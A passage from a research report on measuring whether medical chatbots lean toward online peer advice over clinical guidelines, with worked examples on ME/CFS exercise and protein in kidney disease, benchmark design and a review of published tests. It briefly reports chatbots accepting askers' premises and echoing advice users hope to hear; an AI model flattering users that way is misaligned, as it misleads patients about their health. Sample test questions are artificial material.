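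The best-known trial, PACE, supported that advice. According to *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, it assigned 641 patients to one of four kinds of care. Graded exercise and cognitive behavioural therapy reduced fatigue and improved physical function more than specialist medical care or pacing, in which patients try to stay within their energy limits.

Kingdon, Lowe and colleagues (2022), in *What Primary Care Practitioners Need to Know about the New NICE Guideline*, cite surveys over two decades, with more than 15,000 respondents, in which many more patients reported harm than benefit from graded exercise. A draft guideline that dropped the therapy drew 4,037 comments from 74 organisations, according to a letter from NICE (2021), and patient groups broadly welcomed the change. In the final version, *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome* (2021), NICE tells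 professionals not to offer any programme with fixed increases in activity and not to send patients to the gym.

Before October 2021, a chatbot that repeated the patients' advice not to push through symptoms would have made a forum-leaning error under this report's definition, but the same answer now agrees with the guideline. A chatbot that recommends adding a little exercise every week now contradicts the guideline, even though NICE supported that approach for 14 years and text from those years is probably still in many training corpora.

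It is less certain how right the patients were. NICE's reviewers rated the trial evidence as low or very low quality, and *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, a reanalysis of a major trial, found no improvement in fitness or in time lost from work. But people whose health got worse may be keener to respond to surveys. *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Healthcare*, which opposes graded exercise therapy, cites a survey of 2,274 patients in which 81.1% reported worse symptoms after the therapy. It also cites a follow-up of patients whom clinics had treated with graded exercise and cognitive behavioural therapy. Two to five years later, 31% were at least a little worse, which is worrying but far below the 81.1% in the survey.

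Professionals still disagree about the reversal. White and colleagues (2023), in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, call it a "U-turn" and criticise how NICE handled the evidence. One of them, Paul Garner, argues in King's College London's *Researchers produce systematic critique of 2021 NICE guideline on CFS and ME* that the new advice could harm patients. Peter Barry and colleagues replied for NICE that the critics had misread the guideline or misunderstood the process. Vink and Partyka-Vink (2025), in *The PACE Trial’s GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*, reject the critics' claim that graded exercise doesn't involve fixed increases. Patients seem to have identified a real risk before the guideline acknowledged it, but it is still hard to estimate how many people the therapy harms.

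The reversal also may not apply to people with post-COVID syndrome. NICE reviewed evidence from before the pandemic, warns against assuming that its advice applies to this group, and has a separate guideline for them. But Kingdon and colleagues note that some people with long COVID also receive a diagnosis of ME/CFS. A test question about exercise after COVID therefore has to state the person's diagnosis.

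### The argument for guidelines as the yardstick

The case for scoring chatbots against guidelines has four premises:

1. A test needs a standard that anyone can look up and that doesn't depend on the model.
2. Guidelines usually rest on a more thorough review of the evidence than the practical alternatives.
3. They specify whom each recommendation is for.
4. An answer that departs from the relevant guideline is therefore more likely to be bad for that person than one that matches it.

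Testers can mostly avoid disagreeing about what a guideline recommends by naming the edition they use. For example, two testers who both use the 2021 ME/CFS guideline should be able to agree on what it recommends, whatever they think of it. The vaccine dispute is harder, because testers might disagree about which document is in force. They can still name one, but readers who disagree with that choice may reject the results.

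Critics can challenge the second premise by pointing to weak recommendations. NephJC's *The KDIGO 2024 CKD Guidelines*, a commentary by kidney specialists, notes that most of the data behind low-protein diets predate the wide use of some effective kidney drugs. The review behind the new US protein range took less than three months. But the alternatives also have problems. A panel of doctors would have to rely on the same evidence, usually with less time to read it, and the three dermatologists who looked at Reddit's skin questions all agreed on only about half of them. A standard based on the latest study would change whenever a surprising result appeared. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. *Meta-analysis of nitrogen balance studies for estimating protein requirements in healthy adults* arrives at 0.83 grams per kilogram, about two grams a day more than the allowance for an 80-kilogram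 adult.

The third premise is true of populations but not of every individual. NICE says its guideline is not mandatory and expects professionals to consider each patient's needs, preferences and values. A doctor who followed it in every case, whatever the patient wanted, would be misusing it. Not every departure is acceptable, though. A tester can accept an answer that adapts the usual advice if the user has explained why it doesn't suit them, but "everyone at the gym eats 176 grams" doesn't explain that.

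Graded exercise is a counterexample to the fourth premise. A model that agreed perfectly with the guideline in 2015 would have recommended the therapy to eligible patients, including some who would have got worse. This doesn't refute the premise, which claims only that departures from guidelines are worse on average. Trusting patient communities whenever they disagree with a guideline would have worked better for some people with ME/CFS, but it would also have meant accepting the wrong diagnoses that some heart failure groups confirmed. Before 2021, nobody had a simple rule for telling these cases apart. A concordance score can't reveal errors in the guideline, so researchers shouldn't present it as a measure of whether advice is correct.

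Another view is that a good adviser should explain disagreements rather than aim to match a guideline. NICE asks professionals to do something similar by explaining that some people with ME/CFS have found that exercise programmes make their symptoms worse, while others have found them helpful or noticed no difference. For the healthy 80-kilogram adult, a good answer might give the current US goal of 96 to 128 grams, explain that 64 grams is enough to meet most people's basic needs, and mention that researchers dispute whether everyone needs the higher amount.

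The same approach would be misleading on a settled question. An answer that presents two sides on whether vaccines cause autism lends credibility to a false claim. A long account of a disagreement can also leave the person unsure what to do. A reasonable compromise is to count an explanation as concordant if it makes clear what the guideline recommends for that person and represents any real dispute fairly.

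### Choosing test questions

These objections suggest a rule for choosing questions. A question belongs in a test of forum-leaning errors if it meets all of these conditions:

- It describes the person well enough to identify the relevant population in a named, current edition.
- The guideline answers it, and the answer key accepts every course that the recommendation allows. A weak recommendation usually allows several.
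- No other official body in that country gives the same person incompatible advice, and no court case has put the recommendation's status in doubt.
- Common peer advice differs from the guideline in a known direction.

Testers can put disputed questions in a separate set and score whether the answers explain the dispute.

"How much protein should I eat?" is a poor test question, even if it includes the person's weight, because a healthy American has two official figures to choose from. A better question is whether a 45-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms and has worsening stage 3 kidney disease should eat a gram per pound of body weight, like everyone else at the gym. KDIGO suggests 64 grams a day for such a person and advises against exceeding 104, while the gym rule gives 176. The answer key should mark 176 wrong but need not require exactly 64, because that figure is only a suggestion. The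 question should also remain valid for a while, because KDIGO's update to the chapter containing its diet advice concerns new evidence on drugs.

A question from someone in England with ME/CFS who wants to add five minutes of walking every week does not meet the last condition, because many patients now give the same advice as NICE. It is still useful as a control. A model that relies on patient forums should answer it correctly, but one that relies on professional text from before 2021 may answer it wrongly, and training that model on more of that text would make the error worse.

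## How to measure divergence from guidelines

Most tests of medical chatbots count correct answers. Researchers can't tell from this count alone whether chatbots give forum-style advice, because a model can be wrong in ways unrelated to forums. They also have to record the advice people commonly give one another online and check how often the wrong answers match it.

No published benchmark seems to test exactly whether models follow peer advice where it differs from clinical guidelines. The closest is *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a model to compare different editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, and turned each real difference into a patient case. This produced 731 cases where US and international advice differ and 630 where the advice recently changed.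 The same method could be used to compare common peer advice with one edition.

### Choosing questions and recording both answers

Researchers choose questions that a current guideline answers differently from common peer advice, and record both answers before they test any model.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) offers a good template for recording the guideline's answer. Its answer key links each medical claim to the issuing organisation, the document's title, year and version, and the exact passage, so anyone who doubts a grade can trace it to the source text. The key also gives the population, threshold, region and certainty of the evidence where they apply.

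Peer advice is harder to record than guidelines because it has no official version. Researchers could collect about 50 posts and pages that address the question, have two people label what each recommends, and calculate the share that give the most common answer. If the pages are evenly split, there is no common advice for a model to lean towards, and researchers should drop the item. They should count forum threads, blogs and commercial pages separately, since blogs and commercial pages supply more of the training text than forums do.

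Recording what earlier editions of the guideline recommended also helps. A chatbot that tells someone with ME/CFS to do a little more exercise every week may have learned that from NICE's 2007 guideline. When an old guideline and current peer advice agree, we can't tell from a wrong answer which of them the model learned from.

The items should also include both questions where peers recommend more than the guideline, as gym advice does for protein, and questions where they recommend less, such as how urgently to see a doctor. If peers always recommended the higher number, a model that generally gives high numbers would seem to lean towards forums.

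### Writing each question in several registers

Researchers then write every question in several registers, meaning styles that mark who is speaking. Here are three versions of one item.

| Register | Question |
|---|---|
| Plain | I'm 45, weigh 80 kg and have stage 3 kidney disease that is getting worse. Should I eat a gram of protein per pound of body weight a day? |
| Forum post | 45, 80kg, stage 3 ckd and its getting worse. should i be doing a gram of protein per lb a day?? |
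| Clinical note | 45-year-old, 80 kg, progressive stage 3 CKD. Asks whether to consume 1 g protein per lb body weight daily. |

All three versions contain the same facts, but rewording a question can easily change them. In *Demo* (2025), software rewrote "What are some healthy ways for me to manage my eating disorder?" in the style of someone who leaves out details, and produced "How can I control my food intake?" The new question doesn't mention the eating disorder, so a reasonable answer to it could be dangerous for the person who asked the original. A clinician should check that every version still calls for the same advice.

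Tests should vary the answer a user hopes for separately from the register of the question, because a model may repeat online peer advice only to please a user who wants to hear it. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) used 368 research reviews to create 11,776 questions about treatments, in matched positive and negative versions. The questions averaged 4.49 on a jargon scale from 1 to 6, so they are a better model for varying a user's hopes than for imitating forum posts.

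### Sampling and grading

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so researchers ask each version of a question repeatedly, in a new conversation each time. Bergamaschi and colleagues ran each case five times. With 200 items, three registers and five runs of each version, the test would produce 3,000 answers.

These answers contain much less information than 3,000 independent ones would. A model that has the kidney limit wrong, for example, will probably get it wrong in most of its 15 answers to that item. If answers to the same item have a correlation of 0.6, the set is equivalent to about 320 independent answers (3,000 / (1 + 14 × 0.6)). For a score of 70%, the margin of error is then about 5 percentage points, whereas treating all the answers as independent would give 1.6. Bergamaschi and colleagues avoid this mistake by resampling whole cases, with all their runs, when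 they calculate margins of error.

Dietitians or clinicians grade the answers without knowing the model's name or the register of the question. They see only a neutral description of the person and the chatbot's answer. Two people grade each answer independently, and a third settles disagreements. Ideally, the graders also don't know which wrong answer is the popular one, because a grader who expects forum advice might see it where it isn't. Instead, they write down the advice in each answer, such as "eat 176 grams a day", and someone else compares it with the two recorded answers.

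Some answers will state the protein limit for people with kidney disease in one sentence and recommend a gram of protein per pound of body weight in the next. Graders need a rule for these answers, and the most useful is to judge what a typical reader would do after reading the whole answer. Refusals count as a different kind of error, and researchers should report them separately.

### The measures

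Every answer now falls into one of three groups: concordant, forum-leaning or wrong in some other way.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Concordance, C | Concordant answers / all answers |
| Forum-leaning rate, F | Forum-leaning errors / all answers |
| Other errors, O | Other errors / all answers |
| Direction of error | F / (F + O) |
| Register gap | C for clinical phrasing − C for forum phrasing |

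C, F and O add up to 100%. The direction of error is the share of mistakes that match peer advice.

For open models, researchers can also measure a preference without asking for an answer. They feed in the question followed by each recorded answer and calculate how probable the model finds each one:

d = log P(guideline answer | question) / n₁ − log P(peer answer | question) / n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. Without dividing by length, the longer answer would usually score lower, because every extra token lowers the total probability. Suppose the guideline answer has 12 tokens and a log-probability of −18, and the peer answer has 8 tokens and a log-probability of −10. The averages are −1.5 and −1.25, so d is −0.25 and the peer answer is slightly more likely per token.

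This measure works on a model that has only been pretrained and can't yet hold a conversation, so researchers can use it to compare models before and after fine-tuning. It can also detect a change too small to alter the final answer. However, it is sensitive to wording. "A gram per pound" is a stock phrase that may score well whoever is asking. Researchers can check for this by calculating d again for a healthy lifter and comparing it with the value for the lifter with kidney disease.

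### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 items, collecting one answer per item, then trains the model further on medical text and repeats the test.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant | 140 | 164 |
| Forum-leaning | 42 | 26 |
| Other errors | 18 | 10 |
| C | 70% | 82% |
| F | 21% | 13% |
| O | 9% | 5% |
| Direction of error | 70% | 72% |

The margin of error for the first C is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6 points. Since both tests use the same items, the margin for the improvement depends on how many answers changed. If 30 answers became concordant and 6 became discordant, the gain is 12 points, give or take 6, so the training almost certainly helped.

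After the training, the model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but about seven in ten still match peer advice. If the training had mainly corrected peer advice, the result might have been 164 concordant answers, 18 forum-leaning errors and 18 other errors. The direction (the share of errors that match peer advice) would then have fallen to 50%, but C (the share of concordant answers) would still be 82%, so a developer who published only C would report the same figure for both outcomes.

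The second direction figure has a margin of error of about 15 points because only 36 errors remain. A better model makes fewer mistakes to classify, so it needs a longer or harder test.

A direction of 70% also doesn't prove that forums are responsible. Each question in the table of registers mentions a gram per pound, so a model that agrees with whatever the question suggests would make the same error. Leaving the popular answer out of some questions would help detect this.

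C has no natural pass mark either. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) cites large studies which estimate that real medical care matches guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time. Treating patients is harder than answering written questions, so researchers should give the same items to dietitians for a fairer comparison. They could also give the items to regular forum users to check whether they recorded the right peer answers.

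### Success across phrasings

A model can have a high average score and still give unreliable advice. Suppose its answer to any one phrasing of a question agrees with the guidelines 95% of the time. If its successes are independent, the chance that it gets ten phrasings right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten right, it would need to succeed on each about 99% of the time.

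In practice, answers to different phrasings are not independent, since a model that applies the kidney limit in one phrasing will tend to apply it in most others. The true figure should therefore lie between 60% and 95%. Researchers can measure it directly as the share of items on which every phrasing gets a concordant answer. This is a strict standard, but a person who asks once doesn't benefit from the good answers the chatbot would have given to other wordings.

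### What HealthBench measures

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of chatbots' health answers. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a question for the model to answer. The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty for misleading the user. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). An answer's score is its total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

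When points are added up, an answer that omits a guideline's advice can outscore one that gives it. Suppose a rubric awards 8 points for stating the protein limit in kidney disease, 5 for asking about recent blood tests and 4 for plain language. An answer that does everything except state the limit scores 9 out of 17 (53%), while one that only states the limit scores 8 (47%). *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese benchmark, calls HealthBench's scoring "compensatory" and uses a threshold instead, so that good points can't simply offset a missed one.

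OpenAI released HealthBench with two variants. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult examples, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. HealthBench Professional, which followed in 2026, has 525 conversations started by medical professionals. About a third come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

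OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores out of 100, as revised in September 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The scores include an adjustment for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On the Professional test, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by 3.5 points.

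Scores from different years are hard to compare for the same reason. An earlier OpenAI chart, which shows no sign of a length adjustment, gives GPT-5 with extended reasoning a score of 67.2 on the original HealthBench, while GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score is 56.9. This probably doesn't mean that the newer model gives worse medical advice. At the current penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters, the whole difference would be explained if GPT-5's answers were about 1,700 characters longer, though other changes to the test may have contributed.

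OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models and recommends the Professional version to track progress. The Decoder reports that in an earlier round on that version, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

None of these scores can show whether a model leans toward forum advice. HealthBench tests some advice norms, including when to refer someone to emergency care and when to ask for more information, but its score doesn't record which way an answer went wrong. A chatbot could lose about as many points for sending everyone to hospital as for sending nobody. The benchmark also doesn't pose the same question in different registers, and its averages hide unreliable answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports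 that worst-case performance is about a third lower than the average.

HealthBench's link to guidelines is also indirect. *GAPS* (2025) criticises it for having no formal connection between its criteria and the medical evidence, so it is unclear whether guidelines support the answers it counts as correct. The problem may be modest in practice, since Kaul and Khurshid could trace about 86% of the Professional version's criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or similar document.

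HealthBench is a good source of raw material for measuring divergence. Researchers could pick out criteria where a guideline and common peer advice conflict, then reread the answers that failed them and record the direction of each error. This would take far less work than writing 200 items from scratch. The original HealthBench would suit this purpose better than the Professional version because the Professional version's users are clinicians, who don't write like worried patients.

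### Exam questions

Before HealthBench, researchers mostly tested medical models on multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. The best models now score around 90% or more on these, which leaves little room to measure improvement. The format also makes the task easier by including the correct answer among the options, which someone asking about a sore knee wouldn't provide.

Zada, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis*, removed the answer options from 94 questions in a US licensing exam and gave them to GPT-4. Three experts and three non-experts judged the replies against the official answers. The six unanimously accepted only 31% of the replies as correct, a lower rate than any individual judge's, which ranged from 41% to 54%. Even with the official answers, all six gave the same verdict on only 34% of replies.

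GPT-4 is far behind current models, but the problem with the exam questions remains. One question is what range of white blood cell counts covers half of a normally distributed population. Few people who feel ill would ask a chatbot this, and no forum has a popular wrong answer to it. Exam questions could measure the direction of divergence only if someone rewrote them to include common peer advice as a wrong option.

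### How far to trust the graders

Paying dietitians to read 3,000 answers is expensive, so most large tests use a model as the grader. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades on HealthBench with doctors' grades and found that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether an answer was factually accurate. All three agreed in 3,380 cases (66%). Even if every unanimous verdict was right, GPT-4.1's accuracy as a judge could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, because the data include nothing to check its other verdicts against.

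Doctors themselves disagree about much of this material. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so strict or lenient individuals were not the main reason. Disagreement was highest on whether the model had asked for enough context (30.0%) and on emergency referrals (25.8%). Both involve norms for giving advice, so a test of whether models lean towards forum advice would depend on some of the judgements doctors agree on least.

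In the same analysis, missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of disagreement about two and a half times, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Describing the person fully should therefore make grading more consistent, but not by much, because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Answers are easier to grade against a written answer key. When Jia and colleagues asked GPT-4o to decide whether a model had expanded a clinical abbreviation correctly, its decisions matched human ones on 98% of a 50-answer sample. Whole treatment plans are harder to grade. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade plans on a four-point scale from "adherent" to "major deviation", and it gave exactly the same grade as physicians for 178 of 200 plans (89%). This agreement is high, but they appear to have measured it on the same 200 cases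 they used to adjust the grader's instructions. Gemini models also wrote the cases and produced the answers, so any blind spot they share with the grader would be hard to detect.

A model grader that learned from the same web pages as the chatbot may share its blind spots and accept a gram per pound. Suppose, in the invented example, that the grader wrongly passes 8 of the 42 forum-leaning answers and makes no other mistakes. It agrees with the dietitians on 96% of answers, but C rises from 70% to 74% and the direction of error falls from 70% to 65%. Because a high overall agreement rate could hide such mistakes, researchers should check a model grader separately on answers that humans marked as forum-leaning.

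The answer key can also mislead a grader. Kaul and Khurshid describe a patient whose pancreatitis resolved with ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. They gave Gemini the drug's official label as its source of truth, and Gemini approved "ineffective" as the correct answer even though the label didn't discuss using the drug for pancreatitis. When a guideline doesn't cover a question, a grader may likewise treat the omission as a "no", which is another reason to leave such questions out.

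For many nutrition answers, arithmetic can replace some of the judgement. A program can add up the protein or sodium in a meal plan and compare the total with a limit. *NutriOrion* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated diet plans for 330 stroke patients partly by measuring how often the plans broke rules on interactions between food and medicines. Confident prose doesn't affect the results of checks like this, though they don't measure whether advice is clear or kind.

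### Finding out whether the corpus caused the lean

If a model leans towards peer advice, the next step is to find out whether it learned this from its training text. Researchers can do this only for models whose training text is publicly available, and the methods differ greatly in how strong their evidence is.

The cheapest way to test whether the model's errors are linked to its training text is to search the corpus. What's In My Big Data, the tool that Jia and colleagues used for their support ratios, counts and retrieves documents that contain given words. Researchers could use it to calculate a ratio for each of the 200 items and test whether the model makes more forum-leaning errors where the ratio favours peer advice. Jia and colleagues studied 12 claims, which were too few to establish a link, but with 200 items a correlation of about 0.14 would be statistically significant.

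Such searches have practical problems. Jia and colleagues lost access to the index for one of their three corpora partway through the study, and they found a "shockingly large" fraction of low-quality and duplicated documents, which can distort counts. Even a strong correlation could have another explanation, because peer advice that few web pages dispute is probably also advice that few fine-tuning examples correct. Measuring d before any fine-tuning would help rule that out.

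A more direct approach starts from the model's answer and searches the training text for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training text, retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks those documents by relevance. The search uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, without reading the whole corpus.

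This method works poorly on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each one ranked the true source. Chatbots usually put health advice in their own words, so the method is likely to do poorly there too. A match doesn't prove much either. If thousands of shops, blogs and forum threads contain the words "a gram of protein per pound", removing the top-ranked one would probably change nothing.

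Jia and colleagues suggest influence functions for future work. These estimate, without retraining the model, how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular training document counted slightly more. They don't need an exact match in wording, so they could in principle connect a polished answer to a rambling forum post. But the estimates are approximate, and a large model and a whole corpus require a great deal of computation.

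The most convincing evidence would come from changing the corpus and retraining the model. Soldaini and colleagues validated Dolma by training a model with about a billion parameters on it, and the model did better on average than the most comparable one of its size. So an experiment at that scale is realistic for a research group.

The obvious experiment is to remove health forums and blogs from the training data, replace them with the same amount of other text, and apply identical fine-tuning. The results would be hard to interpret because the replacement changes the corpus in many ways at once. The model might give better protein advice because it saw fewer gym posts, or worse advice on everything because it saw less ordinary conversation.

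A neater experiment would randomly assign the 200 items to two groups. Researchers would edit the pages relevant to one group to agree with the guideline and leave the other group's pages alone. They would then train a single model on all the pages, with the unedited items serving as the control. If the model made fewer forum-leaning errors on the edited items, either the edits or chance would explain the difference. With 100 items in each group, a fall in F from 21% to 11% would be barely detectable, so d, which registers small shifts, would be the better measure. Some of the effect might also spread to the unedited items, since a model trained on better advice about protein may give better advice about creatine.

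Small models may also copy their training text more crudely than large ones, or fail to learn the rarer advice. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes before applying the result to a chatbot like ChatGPT.

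## What tests of chatbots' health and nutrition answers have found

The fourth premise is that chatbots' answers depart from guidelines in ways that matter. Researchers have tested chatbots with questions from patients and doctors, photos of meals, and requests for diet plans, and found many bad answers. But none of these tests seems to have recorded what peers commonly advise on the same questions, so they are better evidence that chatbots make mistakes than that the mistakes come from forums.

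### Questions written to strain the chatbots

In February 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok ten questions on each of five topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises the resulting paper, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. The researchers graded 30% of the 250 answers as somewhat problematic and 20% as highly problematic. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. They also looked for false balance, where an answer gives unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones.

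The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. They did worse on open questions, which usually asked for a list, than on closed ones, which often had one correct answer. Open questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Asking for a list may cause some of these problems, because a chatbot that can produce only three well-supported options may add two weaker ones when asked for five.

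The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or inadvisable treatments, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots mislead ordinary users. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have overstated the problem. The answers are also nearly two years old, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The ranking of topics is uncertain because each topic had only ten questions, and the nutrition questions may have been harder than the vaccine questions.

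The summary's figure for Grok looks wrong. It lists 29 of Grok's 50 answers as highly problematic, which would leave only about 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined, yet it also reports no significant difference in quality among the five. The 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic answers.

The chatbots rarely added caveats and refused to answer only twice. Both refusals came from Meta AI, in response to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that no chatbot gave a fully accurate list when the researchers asked for scientific references.

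### Questions that patients ask

Draelos and colleagues used questions closer to the ones people ask, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" They took 91 from a Google dataset of common searches and collected another 131, mostly about children's and women's health, using a search engine. Between September and December 2024, they typed each question into four public chatbots without further instructions. Doctors rated all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

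The doctors judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, compared with 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. An answer counted as problematic if it fell below the standard of a specialist's written reply, so the category included rambling or incomplete answers as well as dangerous ones. The share of answers that could harm someone who followed them ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

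Several of the unsafe answers were about food and drink. More than one chatbot suggested giving water to a baby, which can cause a fatal electrolyte imbalance in young infants. When asked how to lose weight in ten days, Llama recommended eating 500 to 750 fewer calories a day than needed to maintain weight, which could be too large a cut for a child or a small woman. Gemini recommended potassium-rich foods for high blood pressure without mentioning that extra potassium can be dangerous for people with kidney disease. The most common problem overall was answering without first asking about the person's history.

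These ratings measure the quality of the answers more than their agreement with guidelines. Only one doctor rated the answers to each question, and the standard was that doctor's judgement rather than a named guideline.

Newer chatbots may do better, though the evidence on patients' questions is limited. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 11 answers from each of four chatbots about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made inaccurate or misleading statements in four answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none. However, a chatbot that makes such statements in a fifth of its answers would still have about a 9% chance of making none in 11 answers. No answer met the study's definition of potentially harmful.

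### Questions that doctors ask

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 harder cases, based on written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors rated the harm each action would do if taken or, if it was appropriate, the harm of leaving it out. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The researchers have updated the benchmark with tests up to mid-2026.

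The researchers tested 20 recent or well-known models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model's advice was better than none. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and models were much more likely to leave out an important test than to recommend a dangerous drug.

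It is hard to tell how much general models have improved since the first version of the benchmark. PPC Land, a news site, reported in January 2026 that leading models were making 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases. The newer rates are not directly comparable because they count cases with errors rather than individual errors, and the lowest are for clinical tools, not general models.

The omission rate probably overstates how much models fail to communicate. The grading software often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might leave to the doctor who asked. Every model did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, which is more worrying.

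#### Models from late 2026

The newest models rarely miss a dangerous condition in a written summary of symptoms, but they raise many false alarms. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) gave 20 models summaries of 900 synthetic patients. Each model could flag one condition that needed more than a routine visit, such as a scan or an urgent referral.

| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases flagged as serious |
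|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

GPT-5.2 missed about as few serious cases as the newest models but referred many more patients who didn't need a referral. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, missed half of the serious cases.

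Cortico builds clinical software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It also set aside cases whose correct answer it couldn't establish from the summary, and in an audit these were harder for the models. The miss rates are therefore probably too low for complicated patients. The test contains no nutrition questions and no messages in a patient's own words.

### Diet plans and photos of meals

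Diet plans are easier to check than most advice because software can add up the nutrients in them. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) asked five chatbots in Turkish for three-day weight-loss plans. They wrote the requests as if from four invented 15-year-olds: a boy and a girl who were overweight, and a boy and a girl with obesity. The chatbots included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1. A dietitian wrote a one-day reference plan for each teenager, based on Turkish and international guidelines.

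The chatbots' plans averaged 695 fewer calories a day than the dietitian's. Calculated from the published statistics, the averages were about 1,530 calories for the chatbots' plans and 2,230 for the dietitian's. Carbohydrate accounted for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall, and the balance of nutrients also differed.

| Share of calories | Dietitian | Chatbots | Reference range, ages 4–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
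| Carbohydrate | 44–46% | 32–36% | 45–65% |
| Protein | 18–20% | 22–24% | 10–30% |
| Fat | 36–37% | 42–45% | 25–35% |

The chatbots' plans were well outside the reference ranges for carbohydrate and fat, although the dietitian's plans were also slightly outside the range for fat, being too high. Protein was within the range. It made up a larger share of the chatbots' plans than of the dietitian's only because the chatbots' plans contained so little food. They had about 20 fewer grams of protein a day than the dietitian's, a difference that Bilen and colleagues describe at one point as an increase.

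Part of the calorie gap arose because each teenager asked for a weight-loss plan. The dietitian, following guidelines, didn't restrict calories for the two who were overweight without obesity, and cut about 500 calories a day for the other two. If the chatbots had made that same cut for all four, it would explain about 250 of the missing 695 calories. As is also common in peer advice, the chatbots accepted the asker's premise that a somewhat overweight 15-year-old should go on a weight-loss diet.

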